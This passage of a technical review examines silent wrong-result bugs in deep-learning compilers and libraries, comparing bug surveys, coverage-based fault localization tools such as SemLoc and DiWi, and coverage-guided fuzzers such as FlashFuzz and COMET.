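In *TENSORBOUND*, Li, Sha and Chen (2026) studied a different kind of mistake, which they call a tensor binding failure. A binding connects a value in the user's program with the operations, memory and execution state that represent it while the program runs. In one such failure, IREE, an open-source compiler and runtime, reused a block of memory for new parameters without first copying the new values into it, so the program continued with the old ones. A softmax that adds when it should subtract would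 not count, because the program still stores the wrong result in the right place and passes it to the right operation.

One survey collected 6,816 issues from IREE, JAX, XLA, PyTorch and Triton, and 693 entries from a public list of security vulnerabilities. Language models screened all 7,509 records and kept 780. Further rounds of review, with two human reviewers checking every proposed removal, reduced these to 264.

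To estimate how many relevant records the first screening had missed, the human reviewers checked a random sample of 600 rejected records and found four that the models should have kept. At that rate, the 6,729 rejected records would include about 45 missed failures, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. The screening therefore kept an estimated 85% of the relevant reports. This estimate covers only failures with enough evidence in the public record.

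Li, Sha and Chen could compare the code before and after a repair for 162 of the 264 reports. After combining duplicates, they had 149 distinct causes. The fault was in the compiler for 101 of these and in the runtime, the software that executes compiled programs, for 48. Three kinds of failure accounted for 103 of the causes. In 37, the software did something without checking whether it was allowed. In 35, it connected two things incorrectly, such as an argument and its position in a list. In 31, it lost information that a later step needed.

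### Can the surveys be compared?

The share of bugs that produce wrong results varies greatly between the surveys, mainly because of how the researchers selected the bugs.

| Survey | Software | Bugs or reports | Wrong results | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | TVM, Glow and nGraph | 575 | 151 (26%) | Compiler bugs with any symptom |
| Chen, Liang and colleagues | Four frameworks | 1,000 | 243 (24%) | Merged fixes, including for failed builds |
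| Tambon and colleagues | Keras | 77 | Not counted separately | Silent bugs only |
| Li and colleagues, urgent issues | `torch.compile` | 138 | 57 (41%) | Marked high priority |
| Li and colleagues, main sample | `torch.compile` | 116 | 116 | Wrong output only |
| Yuan and colleagues | TorchDynamo | 123 | 28 (23%) | Closed issues with a fix |
| Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues | Eight tile-programming projects | 301 | 109 (36%) | Closed issues with a fix |
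| Li, Sha and Chen | IREE, XLA, JAX, PyTorch and Triton | 264 | 168 (64%) | Binding failures, with different labels for each project |
| Ge and colleagues | PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow | 26 | 26 | Wrong results that depend on earlier calls |

Between 23% and 36% of bugs produced wrong results in the four surveys that covered more than one kind of failure and did not select bugs by symptom or priority (Shen et al.; Chen, Liang et al.; Yuan et al.; Rathnasuriya, Song et al.). The definitions differ between surveys, however. Chen, Liang et al. include models with the wrong structure under "incorrect functionality", and their total includes 188 failed builds, which a survey of a compiler's generated code would leave out. Without those builds, incorrect functionality would account for 30% of their bugs.

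The 64% for binding failures is high partly because of how Li, Sha and Chen collected reports from PyTorch. They took only issues that PyTorch's developers had labelled as silent correctness problems in TorchInductor, but used more general bug labels for the other projects. Wrong results or states made up 65 of the 71 reports from PyTorch. The figure would be 53% (103 of 193) without PyTorch, and 45% for IREE alone.

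Surveys also differ in what they count as "silent". Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues put only 23 bugs, or 8% of their sample, under "silent wrong result", with another 55 under "numeric pathology" and 31 in four smaller groups. But the kernel ran to completion in all 109 cases, so most or all of them would count as silent by the usual definition. Comparing the 8% with the 26% for older compilers would wrongly suggest that silent failures are rare in tile programs.

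The root causes are even harder to compare, because the teams sorted bugs by different parts of the system. Li and colleagues might classify a missing guard as a graph-caching bug, Yuan and colleagues as a guard deficiency, and Ge and colleagues as an incorrect reuse of compiled code. The 2026 surveys also draw on some of the same trackers over overlapping periods, so adding up their totals could count the same bug more than once.

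A count also depends on what the researchers looked for. Li and colleagues found five bugs in `torch.compile` that involved cached graphs, while Ge and colleagues found 21 state-dependent bugs in PyTorch. Ge and colleagues covered a longer period, searched for words such as "stale" and "second call", and included wrong gradients and random-number states as well as wrong outputs, so the larger number does not mean that such bugs became four times as common.

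### What issue trackers leave out

People can only report bugs they notice. A crash gives a user an error message to copy into an issue, but a model that trains slightly worse than it should may produce no message at all, and as Tambon and colleagues point out, its user may look for the mistake in their own code first. Yuan and colleagues offer the same explanation for the small number of silent bugs in their sample. Surveys of issue trackers therefore probably underestimate the share of bugs that are silent, but the trackers can't show by how much.

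Li and colleagues used the patterns from their survey to generate new tests and found 23 wrong-output bugs in `torch.compile` that nobody had reported. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority, so these were not just trivial differences that users had chosen to ignore. The search covered only patterns that the researchers already knew, so it can't be used to estimate the total number of unreported bugs.

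The trackers also contain reports from researchers who test compilers with fuzzers. None of the filters that Li and colleagues describe removes these reports, though Ge and colleagues excluded those from their own tool. A survey's counts therefore partly reflect which bugs earlier testing could find. For example, if a popular fuzzer generates many unusual shapes but never changes a model's state between calls, its reports will make shape bugs look more common than state bugs.

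Most of the surveys use closed issues or merged fixes, because these contain the information needed to identify a root cause. This favours bugs that developers could reproduce, understand and repair. It may leave out bugs that appear only on rare hardware, after days of training or in a company's private model.

Surveys that count only bugs confirmed by developers may include too few numerical bugs compared with clear-cut errors such as writing to the wrong element. Li and colleagues excluded issues that developers had described as expected behaviour or had closed without a fix, which removed 93 of their 253 reports of wrong output (37%). Some of those reports were surely mistaken. But developers and testers often disagree about whether a numerical difference is a bug, as they did over the CPU and GPU results that differed by about 1.07 billion. A survey that follows the developers' decision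 leaves out such disputed cases.

Even for bugs that developers have fixed, the root cause is partly a matter of judgement. Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues found inconsistent labels for 151 of their 401 reports, then discussed them and removed 100 from the sample. If a compiler converts a value to the wrong format and a later operator overflows, one reader might blame the conversion and another the operator. Such choices are unlikely to change the finding that data types and operators cause more bugs than thread scheduling, since the counts are 147 and 16. Differences of a few bugs between categories are much less reliable.

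### Labels that come close to control flow

None of these surveys labels bugs by whether failing runs execute different code from passing ones, so they can't show how often coverage misses a bug. A few of their labels are related, but none is enough to determine whether the executed code differed.

Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues classified only four of the 109 bugs that gave incorrect results as bugs in control flow and scheduling. This category describes the compiler's mistake, not the difference between two runs, so the count doesn't show how many bugs changed the execution path. The category includes incorrect masks, for example, which need not change the path. A bug outside the category, such as one in an operator, might occur only in a branch for one data type, and coverage could then show that no test had used that type.

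The triggers that Li and colleagues recorded are more informative. Thirteen of the bugs needed extreme inputs to a numerically sensitive operator. Those in which only the tensor's values were extreme, not its shape or format, are probably same-path bugs. Another seven bugs, in transforming operators, needed a non-default parameter. These are harder to classify because the compiler may have had a separate branch for that parameter.

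Li, Sha and Chen attribute 37 of the 149 causes to a missing check, and developers repaired 34 of these by adding or strengthening one. Many of the 34 were probably missing branches, which coverage of the faulty program could not have revealed. Another 35 causes were incorrect connections between values, operations or positions. Developers repaired 33 of these by correcting the connection, which need not change the execution path. These figures can't be converted into a share of silent bugs that coverage would miss, because some of the 149 causes led to crashes or hangs and because, as Li, Sha and Chen note, their categories for failures and repairs partly overlap by definition.

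The surveys have collected much of the material needed to measure that share directly. For 117 of the 149 causes, developers had added a regression test that fails on the faulty code and passes after the repair. Researchers could run each test on the faulty code alongside a similar test that passes there, and compare the coverage of the two. They would have to do this separately for the compiler and the code it generates.

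## Experiments on locating bugs from coverage

Researchers have compared the coverage of failing tests and similar passing tests for ordinary Python functions and for C compilers, though apparently not for deep-learning compilers. Each experiment starts with a failing test, and a tool ranks lines or files by how likely they are to contain the bug. The usual measure of success is how often the tool ranks the faulty line or file first.

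### Bugs inside a single expression

The softmax function with the wrong sign comes from the paper on SemLoc, a tool that locates bugs by checking values. To evaluate it, Yang and colleagues assembled 809 real bugs from 750 Python projects. They started with 966,985 recorded bug fixes and kept those that changed only an expression, such as an operator, a constant or a condition. They also dropped 235 bugs in which a failing test crashed on the faulty line, because the error message already gives the location. An AI agent that had seen only the repaired functions wrote the tests. The average function has 35.5 lines and 19.5 tests, of which 5.1 fail.

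Yang and colleagues tried six formulas for spectrum-based localization. The best one ranked the faulty line first in 16.2% of the programs and among the first five in 62.9%. The low first-place rate doesn't by itself show that passing and failing tests took the same path. Smytzek and Zeller's coverage scores did no better on a set of Python bugs not limited to expressions.

In 185 programs (22.9%), the faulty line tied with at least half of the covered lines, because the same numbers of passing and failing tests executed each of them. Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in four of these programs (2.2%). That figure follows almost entirely from how Yang and colleagues selected the programs. They give tied lines the worst position in the tie, so a line that ties with any other can't come first. The 22.9% is more informative because it measures how often coverage leaves so large a tie.

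Coverage did worst on the 170 bugs in which a condition was too broad or too narrow. The best formula ranked only six of them first. A wrong condition can send failing tests into a different branch from passing tests, so their coverage differs. But the lines inside that branch get the highest scores, while the condition scores lower because passing tests execute it too.

### Checks written by a language model

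SemLoc replaces the record of executed lines with a record of violated constraints. It first gives each assigned value its own name, such as `m_1` and `m_2` for successive values of the variable `m`, so that a constraint can refer to a specific one. A language model then reads the function, the tests and the error messages, and returns up to five suspicious lines and a few constraints. Each constraint is a true-or-false Python expression attached to a place in the code, such as an assignment, the end of a branch or a return. SemLoc inserts it there as a check that records violations without stopping the test. The four models in the experiment wrote an average of 3.4 constraints per program, and SemLoc could turn 99.4% of them into checks.

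SemLoc multiplies each constraint's Ochiai score, which counts violations instead of executions, by a weight for the constraint's location. A check at the return has a weight of 0.3 because a violation there doesn't identify a particular line. In the softmax example, the output check's score therefore falls from a perfect 1 to 0.3. The check on the shifted values has a weight of 0.6, so its score falls from 0.71 to 0.42, and the faulty line has the most evidence.

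These scores alone ranked the faulty line first in 40.9% of the 185 programs with large ties. Yang and colleagues tested whether the constraints had to come from a language model by replacing them with invariants from Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and lists properties that always held. With Daikon's invariants, the faulty line ranked first in 7.0% of the same programs.

Daikon inferred invariants only from passing tests, so they can describe faulty behavior when the faulty line also runs in those tests. In the two passing softmax tests, the shifted values are 1, 2 in one and 0, 1, 2 in the other. Daikon could infer that shifted values are never negative, but correct ones are never positive, and the failing tests also satisfy the wrong invariant. Daikon produced an average of 78 invariants per program, but in 451 of the 809 programs, no failing test violated any of them.

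The language models also wrote many wrong constraints. Of the constraints that failing tests violated, 51.9% did not describe the intended behaviour. For example, one faulty function computed `p = (size/2)-1`, which can give a fraction; the repair uses integer division. A model wrote a constraint requiring `p` to differ from `size/2 - 1`, which rules out the right answer for every even size. Seventeen failing tests violated this constraint, while nine violated a correct one.

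SemLoc therefore treats a violated constraint only as a clue to the bug's location. It marks the constraint's line as verified if the model's patch there makes every failing test pass without breaking a passing one. Although the constraint in this example was wrong, the patch based on it introduced integer division, and all the tests passed. SemLoc also tries a patch on the model's first choice of line, even if passing tests violate the constraint there, as they do in the softmax function.

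The complete method ranked the faulty line first in 81.4% of the 809 programs. The same models did about as well, at 82.0%, when given the same inputs in a single question and without writing constraints. The difference was not significant for any of the four models. Models given only the function reached 50.0%. Most of the advantage over coverage therefore seems to come from a model reading the code, tests and error messages together. The fixes are public and date from 2021 or earlier, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would raise all three figures.

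The patches help a developer decide which answers to trust. SemLoc verified 68.4% of its first choices, and 93.6% of those were correct. When the models answered the single question with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, they were correct 84.1% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the four models, stated confidence worked about as well as patching (95.6% correct against 94.7%).

All these bugs come from general Python code, so the percentages apply to deep-learning frameworks only by analogy. SemLoc also starts from a short function that someone already suspects, whereas an engineer with a miscompiled model may have to search a whole compiler. Language models have done worse on compilers than on other software. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that frontier models working as agents truly resolved fewer than 21% of a set of bugs in the optimising stage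 of LLVM, the compiler infrastructure behind Clang. Repairing a bug is harder than locating it, though, and newer models may do better.

### Clearing innocent files

A compiler's input is a program, so a failing test is a program that crashes the compiler or that the compiler translates wrongly. Experiments on compilers usually rank source files, because a single compilation runs code from hundreds of them. In *Isolating Compiler Faults via Multiple Pairs of Adversarial Compilation Configurations*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 60 GCC bugs, 55 of which made the compiler generate wrong code. Compiling the failing program ran code from an average of 304 of the 380 files they considered.

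*Compiler Bug Isolation via Effective Witness Test Program Generation* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested spectrum-based localization on 90 compiler bugs, half from GCC and half from LLVM. Each bug had one failing program, and the passing programs came from the compiler's own test suite. Applied to whole files, the Ochiai formula ranked the faulty file 448th on average. Many compiler files run for almost any program, so whether a file ran is weak evidence of whether it contains the bug.

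The tool DiWi makes small changes to a failing program's variables, types, operators or constants to produce programs that pass. A witness is a passing program that helps rule out compiler files that don't contain the bug. If a witness differs from the failing program in only one detail, most of the compiler should process the two in the same way, and the few differences in coverage should be close to the bug.

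In one LLVM bug, the failing program subtracts 1 from a 16-bit variable that holds 1. The compiler does this by adding 65,535, which stands for −1 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the sum should wrap around to 0. LLVM wrongly widened the addition to 32 bits, where the sum is 65,536. DiWi replaced the decrement with an increment, and the failure disappeared. Of the compiler statements that ran for either program, 98.7% ran for both. DiWi ranked the faulty file sixth.

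With a single failing program, the Ochiai score of a statement that this program executes simplifies to 1/√(1 + e_p), where e_p is the number of witnesses that also execute it. With three witnesses, the score ranges from 1 for a statement that no witness executes to 0.5 for one that all three execute. DiWi averages these scores over the statements in a file.

DiWi brought the faulty file's average position down to 14, ranking it first for ten of the 90 bugs and in the top ten for 60. Less than half of the improvement in average position came from the witnesses. When Chen, Han and colleagues scored individual statements in the same way but kept the compiler's own test suite, the average position was already 22. Contrasting near-identical programs lowered it from 22 to 14.

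Later tools searched for better witness programs. RecBi also changes the program's loops and branches, and ETEM adds changes aimed at features that matter to compilers. In *Isolating Compiler Bugs by Generating Effective Witness Programs with Large Language Models*, Tu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write the witnesses. The model could, for example, insert a complete `if` statement, whereas RecBi could generate only its condition. On 120 GCC and LLVM bugs, their tool ranked the faulty file first about 24% more often than RecBi and 70% more often than DiWi.

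### When the witness takes the same path

A witness can rule out bug-free files only if it skips at least some of the faulty code. If all witnesses execute every statement that the failing program does, all the executed files tie, like the six lines of the softmax function. Searching for witnesses ever closer to the failing program can therefore be counterproductive, because the closest possible witness has identical coverage.

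Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Compiler Bug Isolation by Leveraging Large Language Models*, describe a GCC bug that comes close to this. Compiling the failing program involves 277 source files. In an hour, RecBi found only three valid witnesses, and all three executed the faulty file. The file as a whole scored 1/√(1 + 3), or 0.5, and ranked 23rd.

Counting how often each file ran moved this file to first place. But across 120 bugs, execution counts improved the faulty file's rank for 47 and worsened it for 34. Counts can differ because the compiler repeated some work on the failing program, but also because of harmless differences between the programs. If the bug only changes a value, the counts may also be identical.

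A witness may also still trigger the bug but produce the correct output. Chen, Han and colleagues show a program that GCC miscompiles, leaving the variable `b` with the wrong final value. A changed version prints `c` instead, which is correct, so a tool would count the failing compilation as a passing one. DiWi leaves print statements alone to avoid this. But another changed version assigns `b` the value it already had, so the output is again correct and DiWi can't detect the mistake.

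### Switching off part of the compiler

A tool can also keep the program fixed and change which parts of the compiler process it. ODFL turns off individual optimisation options until the failure disappears, then compares the coverage of the failing and passing compilations. MultiConf, by Li, Yang and colleagues, does this from three different starting configurations and combines the resulting file rankings. It ranked the faulty file first for 27 of the 60 GCC bugs and in the top ten for 51.

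Before ranking, MultiConf discards every file whose coverage is the same at the failing optimisation level and at a lower level that hides the bug. This reduced the 304 executed files to 129 on average and never discarded a faulty one. So even silent miscompilations can leave a usable difference in coverage if the tester can switch off the optimisation responsible. The coverage differs because one compilation runs the optimisation and the other skips it or does less of it. A developer can use this difference to find the right file even if the code there followed its normal path, but in that case can't use it to separate the faulty line from the rest of the path.

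*Isolating Compiler Bugs through Compilation Steps Analysis* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents CompSCAN, which locates bugs by skipping individual compilation steps. If skipping a step makes the failure disappear, CompSCAN collects the statements whose coverage changed and gives each a score of 1 divided by the number of those statements. One LLVM bug was in a pass that works on LLVM's internal form of the program, where changes to the C source had little useful effect. ETEM, which makes such changes, ranked the faulty file 45th, while CompSCAN ranked it third.

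For the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the table shows how many faulty files each tool ranked first. The fractions are averages over five runs.

| Tool | How it obtains a passing run | 60 GCC bugs | 125 LLVM bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiWi | Changes variables, types, operators or constants | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| RecBi | Also changes loops and branches | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| ETEM | Also changes features that matter to compilers | 16.4 | 18.2 |
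| ODFL | Turns off optimisation options | 14 | 24 |
| CompSCAN | Skips compilation steps | 18 | 32 |

Small differences between these tools mean little, since Li, Yang and colleagues report that ODFL ranked the faulty file first for 20 of the same GCC bugs, rather than 14. Even MultiConf, which did so for 27, ranked the wrong file first for more than half the bugs.

Recent tools either combine coverage with a language model's analysis of the compiler or no longer use passing runs. Qi and colleagues gave a language model the failing program, its output under different settings, summaries of the source files and two rankings from coverage. The model ranked the faulty file first for 42 of 120 bugs. Removing the ordinary coverage ranking reduced this to 29, and removing the failing program reduced it to 19, so the program helped more than that ranking did.

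Zhang, Zhang and Hao (2026), in *HIDE*, looked for the source files that cause bugs in rustc, the Rust compiler. Their tool gives a model descriptions of the source files and a trace of the computations that rustc requested while compiling the failing program. They point out that many of these computations also occur in normal compilation, so their presence alone doesn't identify the faulty file. The tool ranked the faulty file first for 42.1% of 160 bugs.

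### Deep-learning compilers

No one appears to have published a comparable experiment on XLA, TVM or `torch.compile`. Work on fault localization in deep learning often concerns mistakes in users' own systems. The tool in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), for example, looks for faults using information about the training data, model settings and training environment.

The closest evidence comes from Li, Sha and Chen, who examined four archived attempts to diagnose binding failures in IREE. Two attempts reached the failing path and located the damage, and one output also identified where in the code the first invalid decision occurred. Li, Sha and Chen still had to compare the source code before and after the repair to establish which condition that decision had violated. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and none ranked code by coverage.

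The XLA bugs described earlier suggest how well the methods for C compilers would work on deep-learning compilers. In the program that triggers the cumulative-sum bug, changing the constant from 1.75 to 2 makes the test pass. By DiWi's standards the changed program is an excellent witness, because it differs in only one number. But XLA follows the same path for both constants, so every executed statement would get the same score, 1/√2 or about 0.71. Skipping the faulty rewrite would work better. XLA would then add the numbers one by one, the failure would disappear, and the difference in coverage would point to the rewrite, though an engineer would still have to find the mistake inside it.

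Failing and passing runs of the write with an 8-bit index can share one kernel, so there may be no second compilation to compare.

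## Experiments on finding bugs with coverage as the guide

Fault localization starts with a failing test. Testers who don't have one often use coverage to choose inputs, hoping that tests that execute more code will expose more bugs. This approach has found many crashes in deep-learning libraries, but there is little evidence that it finds wrong numerical results.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing of PyTorch and TensorFlow

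In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) built FlashFuzz around libFuzzer, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer. libFuzzer alters strings of bytes, and few random strings make a valid call to a tensor function. FlashFuzz therefore uses a language model to write a harness from the function's documentation. The harness is a short C++ program that turns the bytes into valid arguments.

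The harness for PyTorch's `fmod`, which computes the remainder of a division, uses the first byte of its input to choose one of 12 data types and the second to choose the number of dimensions. The next few bytes set the size of each dimension, and the rest become the tensor's elements. Changing the first byte can turn a tensor of float32 numbers into one of 8-bit integers with the same shape. The language model wrote working harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions.

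Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with three earlier tools, ACETest, PathFinder and TitanFuzz, giving each tool ten minutes per function. They report that FlashFuzz covered more branches in the C++ kernels of PyTorch and TensorFlow, with maximum gains of 101% to 213% depending on the comparison. On TensorFlow, however, its lead was marginal over TitanFuzz throughout and over ACETest after the first three minutes. In longer runs of eight hours per function, FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had confirmed 41 of them and fixed eight when the paper appeared.

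At most 14 of the 42 bugs were silent. The others had symptoms such as segmentation faults, in which a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, and "floating point exceptions". Despite the name, floating point exceptions are crashes unrelated to rounding, usually caused by integer division. A single large negative number triggered one in `fmod`.

Qin and colleagues classified the remaining 14 as inconsistencies between CPU and GPU. Some of these may have been wrong numerical results, but the category also includes crashes on only one device. For example, TensorFlow's `BiasAdd` accepted a two-dimensional tensor on a CPU but aborted on a GPU.

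FlashFuzz can detect some silent bugs because it compares the outputs of the two devices, with a relative tolerance of 1% and an absolute tolerance of 0.001. But the comparison with the earlier tools counted only unique crashes, and FlashFuzz ran on machines without GPUs. The comparison therefore shows that FlashFuzz finds more crashes, but not whether it finds more wrong results. Qin and colleagues leave metamorphic tests, which are better suited to silent bugs, to future work. These tests check a relation between the outputs for related inputs. For example, adding the same number to all of softmax's inputs should leave its outputs unchanged.

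The design of the harness also favours finding crashes. FlashFuzz gives each harness 128 bytes and sets any missing elements to 1, so the fuzzer chooses at most 29 of the numbers in a float32 matrix. This keeps the tests fast, and an odd shape or one extreme value is enough to trigger many crashes. But these inputs would not expose a rounding error that only becomes noticeable in a sum of thousands of different numbers.

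### Did coverage find the crashes?

FlashFuzz differs from the earlier tools in speed and input quality as well as in its use of coverage. On TensorFlow it found 21 crashes and ACETest found three, although the two reached almost the same coverage with about the same number of inputs (39.0 million and 38.5 million). They differed more in the share of valid inputs, which was 95% for FlashFuzz and 39% for ACETest. FlashFuzz also found 25 crashes to TitanFuzz's 13, again with almost the same coverage, but it ran more than 500 times as many inputs. Qin and colleagues measured coverage on slightly older releases than they used for counting crashes, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable.

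They also removed parts of the language model's instructions and tested the resulting harnesses on 100 functions from each library.

| Instructions to the language model | TensorFlow branches covered | TensorFlow crashes found |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,336 | 9 |
| Without the documentation | 593 | 9 |
| Without ready-made code for building tensors | 581 | 0 |

Two versions each lost more than half of the coverage and ended up with almost equal coverage, but the number of crashes found stayed at nine in one and fell to zero in the other. Coverage was therefore a poor guide even to crashes in this test, although the counts are small and the 100 functions included those in which FlashFuzz had already found crashes. Qin and colleagues did not run FlashFuzz with its coverage feedback switched off, which would have shown how much the feedback contributed.

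### Known bugs in `torch.compile`

The number of new bugs a tool finds depends heavily on which symptoms it can recognise. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing tools on bugs that developers have already found and fixed. Li and colleagues did this for silent bugs in `torch.compile`. Of the 116 bugs in their survey, they kept the 77 whose patches they could identify and which they could reproduce on an ordinary CPU or GPU with a released version of PyTorch.

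The researchers ran five existing tools on PyTorch releases 2.0 to 2.7. NNSmith and NeuRI build models from rules about which operators fit together, and Opera reuses tests written for deep-learning libraries. DeepConstr uses a language model to work out which inputs an operator accepts, and WhiteFox uses one to read the source code of the compiler's optimisations and write programs meant to trigger them. The researchers credited a tool with finding a bug if at least one of its tests failed just before the developers' patch and passed after it.

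NeuRI and WhiteFox each found 12 of the 77 bugs, DeepConstr found six, and Opera and NNSmith found four each. Every tool found at least one bug that the other four missed, but together they found only 26, or 34%.

| Type of bug | Bugs in the benchmark | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 33 | 17 |
| Memory | 22 | 6 |
| Graphs | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

In one place Li and colleagues give the number of operator bugs found as 16, but their breakdown adds up to 17.

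Li and colleagues checked operator coverage, meaning whether any tool had generated a program that used a given operator, but did not measure which lines of the compiler the tools executed. Thirteen of the 16 missed operator bugs each involved a single operator, and at least one tool had used each of these operators. The tools missed these bugs because triggering each one required particular inputs, such as a boundary value for a parameter or an extreme number.

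Operator coverage is a looser measure than line coverage, because a test can call an operator without executing the faulty line. For polygamma, though, every test that compiled the operator to C++ executed the faulty one-line rule, so the two measures were equivalent.

The missed memory bugs followed a similar pattern. Eleven involved in-place operations. The tools had used all of these operations except one custom operator, but had not applied them to more complicated kinds of shared memory, such as the views that `unfold` creates. The other five involved changes of memory layout, and again the tools had used every operator but one. In total, the tools had used the relevant operator for about half of the 51 bugs they missed.

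Better coverage could have helped testers find 11 of the 15 graph bugs. Six involved code outside the tensor computation, such as Python's `range`, and five involved changes to the context in which the model runs. The tools rarely generate either, so a list of the features their tests had never used would have shown testers what to add. The other four bugs needed a different kind of check. One showed up only when a tester ran the compiled model on several inputs and noticed that the outputs were suspiciously alike. The tools run each compiled model only once, so they would miss such a bug even if they executed every line of the compiler.

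WhiteFox uses the compiler's source code in another way, to identify the conditions under which an optimisation applies and try to satisfy them. A coverage-guided fuzzer can detect that it has triggered the optimisation only after doing so by chance. WhiteFox was the only tool to find any bugs that required a particular sequence of operators. It found three, and three others went undetected, including one that needed an `unsqueeze` (which adds a dimension to a tensor) followed by a multiplication, a negation and a division.

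### An older benchmark and a simple improvement

An earlier comparison also found that tools missed most known bugs in functions they could call. Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang (2023), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*, collected 627 bugs that PyTorch and TensorFlow users reported between 2020 and 2022. Unlike Li and colleagues, they included crashes and security flaws. They tested three fuzzers, FreeFuzz, DeepRel and DocTer, none of which uses coverage as a guide. The fuzzers' databases included the faulty function for 257 of the bugs, but the fuzzers found only 22 of them.

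Part of this poor result comes from technical problems. DeepRel generated no tests for PyTorch 1.11, the version that contained 50 of the 176 PyTorch bugs it could have found. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues also matched the fuzzers' reports to known bugs by error messages and stack traces, which works better for crashes than for wrong numerical results.

The fuzzers most often missed bugs because they had no way to recognise the inconsistent result. This accounted for 72 cases, although a bug that several fuzzers missed could count more than once. The next most common specific reason, with 46 cases, was that the bug needed a particular combination of inputs. FreeFuzz and DeepRel, for instance, replaced integers only with −1024, −16, −1, 0, 1, 16 or 1024, and none of the three fuzzers tried NaN.

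Shiri Harzevili and colleagues then wrote a simple generator that tries boundary values and data types specific to deep learning. With it, the number of bugs found rose from 10 to 22 for FreeFuzz, from 8 to 20 for DeepRel and from 4 to 18 for DocTer. The improvement came from better inputs to functions that the fuzzers could already call.

### How much of the code do tools reach?

Coverage measurements do reveal large gaps. In their study of 1,000 framework bugs, Chen, Liang and colleagues ran three tools, CRADLE, LEMON and Audee, on MXNet and PyTorch. CRADLE runs published models on different libraries and compares their outputs, while LEMON and Audee also alter the models. The table compares the tools' combined coverage with that of each framework's own tests.

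| Tests | MXNet lines | MXNet branches | PyTorch lines | PyTorch branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's own tests | 70.5% | 11.9% | 64.3% | 23.6% |
| CRADLE, LEMON and Audee together | 24.2% | 4.6% | 10.1% | 1.3% |

The gap was widest in the PyTorch code that implements operators. The three tools executed only 4.4% of its lines, compared with 70.5% for PyTorch's own tests. LEMON and Audee each generated 800 altered models, which added little to the coverage of the eight originals. Chen, Liang and colleagues conclude that such tools need higher coverage, because a test can't expose a bug in code it doesn't run. This is surely right for the 95% of operator code the tools never ran, but the measurements don't show how many bugs the tools would find if they ran it.

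*COMET* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier tools generated models with little variety in their layers, the building blocks of a neural network. The paper tests a tool that aims for two kinds of coverage. The tool favours changes that produce new layer inputs, parameter values or sequences of layers, and gives equal weight to changes that reach new branches in the library.

COMET covered 69.7% of the layer inputs on its list, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier tool. It also roughly doubled the coverage of parameter values, from 25.9% to 50.2%. Yet this much greater variety of inputs raised branch coverage of the relevant parts of TensorFlow only slightly, from 16.0% to 19.4%.

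Of the 21 new bugs that developers confirmed, 18 appeared only with a particular layer input, parameter or sequence, so Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that covering each type of layer is not enough.

Of the 32 new bugs COMET found, 23 were crashes, eight produced NaN and only one produced inconsistent numbers. The inconsistency appeared when TensorFlow converted a model to another format and the model applied softmax along the second-to-last dimension.

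COMET's oracle helps explain why it found only one. It measures how far each library's predictions are, on average, from the correct labels. If the two distances are a and b, it reports an inconsistency only when

|a − b| / (a + b) > 0.4.

The oracle therefore reports a bug only if one distance is more than 2.3 times the other. A bug that doubled a model's average error would score 1/3 and go unreported, and two very different outputs equally far from the labels would score 0. With this oracle, more coverage would reveal few additional numerical bugs.

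Other tools that alter models show the same pattern. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing ones rarely reported inconsistent outputs but produced many duplicate reports of crashes and NaNs.

### Bugs planted in code that tests execute

Another way to study the limits of coverage is to plant bugs only in lines that the tests already execute. A test suite that misses such a bug has run the faulty line without detecting the fault. Jia, Zhong and Huang did this with the Python code of Theano, TensorFlow and Keras in *The Unit Test Quality of Deep Learning Libraries*. Each faulty version contained one small change, such as a different comparison, a number increased by 1 or a Boolean value switched from true to false.

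Jia and colleagues give the total as 1,545 bugs, but their counts for the three libraries add up to 1,616. By the per-library counts, the libraries' tests caught 1,040 bugs (64%) and missed 576. Of the bugs caught, 702 made the program crash, 27 made it hang, and 311 violated an assertion. The 887 bugs that caused neither a crash nor a hang most resemble silent bugs, and assertions caught 35% of them. Some of the missed bugs may have been harmless, because a change to the code doesn't always change what the program does.

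When the tests reached the faulty file only through another part of the library, they missed well over half of the bugs. One of these was in the Keras function for mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between predictions and correct values. The faulty version added each prediction to its correct value instead of subtracting one from the other, a sign error like the one in the softmax. The tests executed this line but checked only the type and shape of the result. A single check of the value would have caught the bug. For the six pairs of numbers in another Keras test, the correct result is 49.5, and the faulty function would return about 100.2.

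Jia and colleagues conclude that the tests detected wrong control flow better than wrong values. The tests caught 74% of the changed comparisons but only 34% of the switched Boolean values. However, the conclusion depends partly on how they classified the changes. They counted swapped arithmetic operators as changes to control flow, although turning a plus into a minus need not alter the path a program takes. The tests caught 82% of these swaps, but more than half of the swaps they caught made the program crash. For example, one line in Theano uses a plus sign to join two Python tuples, and subtracting one tuple from another raises an error.

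In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues studied what such bugs do to a complete application. They used three versions of a program that learns to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They planted 1,832 bugs, one at a time, in lines of the application and its libraries that a normal training run executes. In 1,101 cases (60%), training finished without an error message.

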